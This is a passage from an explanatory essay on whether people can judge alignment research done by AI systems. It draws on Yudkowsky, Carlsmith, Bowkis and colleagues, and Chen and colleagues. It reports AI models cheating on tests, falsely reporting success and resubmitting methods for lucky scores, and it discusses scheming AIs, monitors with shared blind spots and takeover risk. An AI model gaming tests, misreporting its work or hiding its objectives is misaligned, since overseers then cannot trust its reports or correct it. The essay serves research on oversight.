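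Experimenters also need questions with known answers to score the judge, whereas developers would need debate most on questions that nobody can check. For Kenton and colleagues, the most important open question is whether their result would carry over to such questions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, object in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.

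## Whether disagreement shows that alignment research cannot be judged

Researchers hope interpretability and debate will help people check what AI systems do. Developers hope AI systems will take over much of the remaining alignment research, and somebody will have to check that work too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has studied alignment for more than twenty years and expects AI much smarter than people to kill everyone, thinks people could not check it reliably. Part of his evidence is a long disagreement between experts.

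In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky described his argument with Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate. He said that both of them were honest, but that after ten years "people can't figure out who's right". He expected people to do even worse with AI systems, which would think in alien ways and might be lying. His reasoning has roughly five steps:

1. Two honest and able researchers have disagreed about alignment for ten years.
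2. People who followed the dispute could not tell which of them was right.
3. So people are bad at judging alignment research, even when honest humans produce it.
4. Research by AI systems will be harder to judge, because they are less like people and may try to mislead them.
5. So people cannot rely on their own judgement to check alignment research by AI systems.

The conclusion is about the people who check the research. Replacing step 3 with "so alignment researchers' results are unreliable" makes it a claim about the experts instead, which requires the bridge premise. Suppose the two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question and the observers split evenly between them. Half of the observers are wrong, so as a group they are poor judges of this question. But one of the experts is right, and the observers could be just as divided whether he was right about 95% of other alignment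 questions or only 55%.

Step 3 also generalises from one famous dispute. People tend to forget disputes that observers settle quickly, so the ones they remember make observers seem worse at judging than they are. Yudkowsky makes an exception for interpretability, where he thinks people can see whether a result is good, and he suggested offering billions of dollars in prizes for such results. The trouble with sparse autoencoders suggests that people are worse at judging interpretability results than he thinks. Still, the exception means that his argument applies mainly to predictions about how a much more capable AI would behave, not to all alignment research.

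The interviewer objected that solutions are usually easier to check than to find. Yudkowsky replied that this is true where people can try a solution and see whether it works, or already know what a good one looks like. A proposal for aligning AI might pass every test while the AI is too weak to do much harm, then fail once the AI is stronger. He compared this to trusting someone with all your money because their strategy worked in a toy model. This is a better argument than the one from disagreement, and it would hold even if he and Christiano had agreed all along.

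### Judging research by its source

In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats such disagreement as evidence about human judgement. He wants AI systems that do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Developers will find it much harder to build such systems if they can't tell good research from bad. An AI may learn to appeal to its evaluators' biases or cheat on their tests, or the evaluators may not know how to assess its work.

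Carlsmith thinks lasting disagreement at least makes it unclear whose idea of top-level research should guide developers. He separates this from the worry that even top-level research may not be good enough. If able people would still disagree after far more research than anyone has done, some of those who decide whether to release an AI system could easily be wrong. But alignment research is young, so its current disagreements are weak evidence about what much more research would achieve.

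Carlsmith also points out that every science has dissenters. Some people reject evolution or believe that the Earth is flat, yet biologists and physicists can still judge each other's work, so disagreement alone doesn't make research impossible to judge. This argument is weaker as a reply to Yudkowsky, because outsiders have independent reasons to discount flat-earthers, such as photographs from space, but nothing comparable to settle Yudkowsky's dispute with Christiano.

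People often judge research partly by where it came from. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask whether its authors have a good reputation and whether other physicists reviewed it. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't have invented it. If Bob were superintelligent, he could have invented it, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

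This supports step 4 of Yudkowsky's argument. People who followed his dispute with Christiano could at least assume that both men were saying what they believed. If developers can't assume this about an AI system, they have to be better at judging the work itself.

### Which alignment research people can judge

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds according to how people can evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples from alignment research |
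|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | They check whether a number has improved | Reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks |
| Scientific | They use experiments, predictions and mathematical checks | Finding that models trained to write insecure code also misbehave in other ways |
| Conceptual | They think and argue, because no test is available in time | The original proposal for debate, or a safety plan for AI that does not exist yet |

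Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two kinds of research. Alignment researchers who run experiments have some advantages over biologists, since they can inspect every part of a model and repeat tests at computer speed. People have a much weaker record with conceptual research. As evidence, Carlsmith cites the persistent disagreement in philosophy, politics and attempts to predict the distant future.

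The argument from disagreement is more convincing here than it was as an argument that philosophers are usually wrong. Long disputes suggest that a field has no agreed way to check its answers, and developers would need one to train an AI on people's ratings. Yudkowsky's dispute with Christiano is largely conceptual, so it is a reasonable warning about conceptual research but poor evidence about whether people can judge an experiment.

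Research can also become easier to judge over time. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. The debate method was mostly a conceptual proposal in 2018, but it is now partly testable.

How much the weak record matters depends on how much conceptual research is still necessary. Alignment researchers disagree about this too. Carlsmith has met people who think conceptual research is basically the only kind that matters and others who think it is irrelevant. He assumes that people will need a lot of it to safely build AI far smarter than themselves. But he is cautiously optimistic that they can build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without first making major conceptual advances, just as they might build a good AI physicist without doing much physics. That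 AI could then help with the conceptual work.

### Good work and true conclusions

Researchers can agree about which work is good while disagreeing about what is true. Carlsmith notes that analytic philosophers often agree on whether an argument is new or an objection is serious, even when they disagree about the big questions. Developers who want an AI to do research as well as the best humans could use these judgments. Carlsmith still thinks such fields have enough disagreement to be a reason for pessimism.

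Agreement about quality is less useful to someone who has to act on the research. Suppose two experts with opposite views read 100 papers and agree that 40 are excellent, 20 on each side. An AI trained on these ratings could learn to write excellent papers for both sides, and half of them would reach a false conclusion. A developer deciding whether to release an AI system needs to know which papers are right, and the ratings don't show this.

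Carlsmith suggests experiments to measure how well people can judge research and to find ways to help them judge it better. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps readers who missed them. They could also train an AI on data that excludes recent results in string theory, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use it to reproduce those results.

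Tests like these would be better evidence about human judgement than one famous dispute, because the experimenters would know the right answers. Carlsmith admits they are hardest to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research. He also doubts that help from AI systems could make just anyone a good judge. Even a large team of ordinary online workers would probably struggle to evaluate new work in string theory, however the organisers divided the task.

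### Errors that nobody disputes

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried about using AI systems for alignment research. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps study the safety of the next. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next AI is to be scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that the assessment could look convincing but be badly wrong, even if none of the AIs doing the research tried to sabotage it.

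Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. A task is fuzzy if it lacks clear standards and reasonable experts may disagree. Expert disagreement is therefore a sign that a task is fuzzy, but some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. For example, people recognise a picture of a bus at once, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks where human judgement is also systematically flawed. Deciding what a test on today's models implies about a more capable model may be such a task.

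Experts can have flawed judgement even when they agree. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted the ether. Their argument would be just as strong if all alignment researchers shared an opinion that was wrong in a way none of them could see, because it rests on flawed judgement and not on disagreement alone. An outsider who looked only for disputes could therefore miss the most dangerous errors.

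Training may make these errors harder to find. Suppose an AI's research contains 100 errors and reviewers would catch 80 of them. If developers train the AI until reviewers find nothing wrong, those 80 errors disappear and the other 20 remain. The research is better, but reviewers no longer see any sign of a problem.

AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI system doing research names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model under study. They also cite 2026 results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. Reviewers can catch many such errors fairly easily today, but this may change as AI systems take on work that is harder to verify.

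### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI is not scheming. All ten assume that a certain theory of AI behaviour, called the persona selection model, is correct. They give no figures, but a simple calculation shows how much the shared assumption could matter:

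1. Before reading the papers, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is scheming, so the odds are 1 to 4.
2. If the theory is correct, each paper's result is half as likely with a scheming AI as with a safe one. Ten independent results then multiply the odds by 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The chance that the AI is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.
3. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that in this case a scheming AI would produce the same ten results as a safe one. The papers then multiply the odds by

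 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101.

4. The chance that the AI is scheming is therefore about 1 in 41, or 2.5%.

A developer who ignored the shared assumption would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 100. More papers that rely on the same theory would hardly help, because the 10% chance that the theory is wrong would remain. Even a thousand of them could not bring the risk below 2.4%. A single equally strong paper that didn't rely on the theory would cut the risk roughly in half.

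None of the ten papers contradicts another, so the problem comes from their agreement, as it did with the papers that assumed the exponential time hypothesis. Developers could reduce the problem by basing their assessment on a few key papers. But if an AI chooses those papers, developers have to trust its choice. Some shared assumptions will also be hard to find, particularly if copies of the same AI system wrote all the papers and tend to assume the same things.

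### No safe way to learn from failure

Scientists often correct their errors by testing ideas and discarding those that fail. Physicists gave up the ether after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this process, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake. At any given time, researchers may be unable to tell whether alignment research is mostly right or mostly wrong, which would make the field's reliability unknown rather than low.

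Carlsmith accepts that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent AI would take over the world if it had the chance, but he argues that people can often predict what they have not tested. For example, he can be confident, before handing Bob a knife, that Bob won't stab him. This is a fair point, but people know a lot about how other humans behave, whereas they would have to judge a new AI partly from experience with weaker ones.

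Smaller failures provide some feedback. If developers predict that a model won't cheat and it then does, they learn that something was wrong with their methods, usually without a catastrophe. Such feedback would help least with an AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do serious harm, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

### AI researchers and fixed tests

People can check some alignment research without having to judge a difficult argument. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI researchers try to reduce ten known problems in language models. These included giving in to a user's mistaken opinion, making false statements under pressure, and answering harmful requests in disguise. The AI researchers were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and five of them worked on each problem in parallel:

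1. Each AI researcher read a survey of earlier research and a ranking of the methods tried so far, then proposed a way to train a small language model.
2. Another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The AI researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests.
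4. The AI researcher then started again with a new proposal, for up to 48 hours in total.

Chen and colleagues scored each test by how much of the gap to a perfect result the training closed, so a model that improved from 60% to 80% would score 50%. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which for two tests is the square root of the product of their scores. A method that closed half of the gap on both tests would score 50% overall, while one that closed the whole gap on one test and none on the other would score zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

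For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also did better than the original model on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost all trials where another AI tried to provoke it in conversation. When the AI researchers had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

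Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. These ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting an AI researcher from a human idea didn't improve its results.

This comparison put the humans at a disadvantage because they could not test and improve their ideas. The AI figure was also the best of roughly 150 scores, so luck probably raised it. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average.

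An early experiment came closer to how companies develop their own models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Trained on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The scores cover only the same ten problems, so they don't show that the two versions were almost equally safe overall.

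These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that nobody can judge alignment research. Two people could disagree about which training method should work and still agree on which one scored best. But the experiments don't refute Bowkis and colleagues, who are concerned about research without such tests. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues when they say that the results may not extend to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. Researchers can't write a test for a failure they haven't thought of, and a good test score doesn't guarantee good behaviour in real use.

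In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a web version of the same study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner write that fixes are judged by an objective benchmark rather than by a fallible human. The paper's narrower title and more careful wording are better, because people still had to choose the tests and decide what counted as a failure, and AI systems graded some of the answers.

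AI monitors confirmed that the AI researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an AI researcher resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best for their problems came from cheating. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8 both approved the code and reviewed the suspected cases, so the checks may share blind spots with the AI researchers.

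### What experts would fund

Experts may accept the same test results but disagree about what to study next. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 specialists to rate up to 105 areas of technical AI safety and security research, to find out which they considered most worthwhile. Only 53 took part. They scored the areas they knew from 1 to 5 on how much solving each area's problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether $10 million would bring clear progress within two years. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores.

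Respondents agreed most about work on evaluating and monitoring AI systems. The five areas whose ratings varied least were all of this kind, and four of them ranked in the top 15. Respondents disagreed most about how to put safety mechanisms into practice. Ratings also varied widely for some areas of hardware and infrastructure security and for several areas of basic theory, especially on whether progress was feasible.

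The exact ranking means little because so few people rated each area. The top area, predicting which new abilities AI systems will gain as they grow, scored 21.25. Only three people rated its importance, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 1, its score would have fallen to 17, level with the area in fifteenth place. Respondents may also have overrated their own specialities, which O'Brien and colleagues could not check because the survey was anonymous. Still, 52 of the 53 respondents named at least one area they considered both important and ready for progress.

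The agreement about evaluation fits Carlsmith's view that people find measurable research easier to judge. The disagreement about hardware security fits it less well, since engineers can test hardware too. But respondents were predicting what $10 million would achieve in two years, and nobody could check those predictions at the time.
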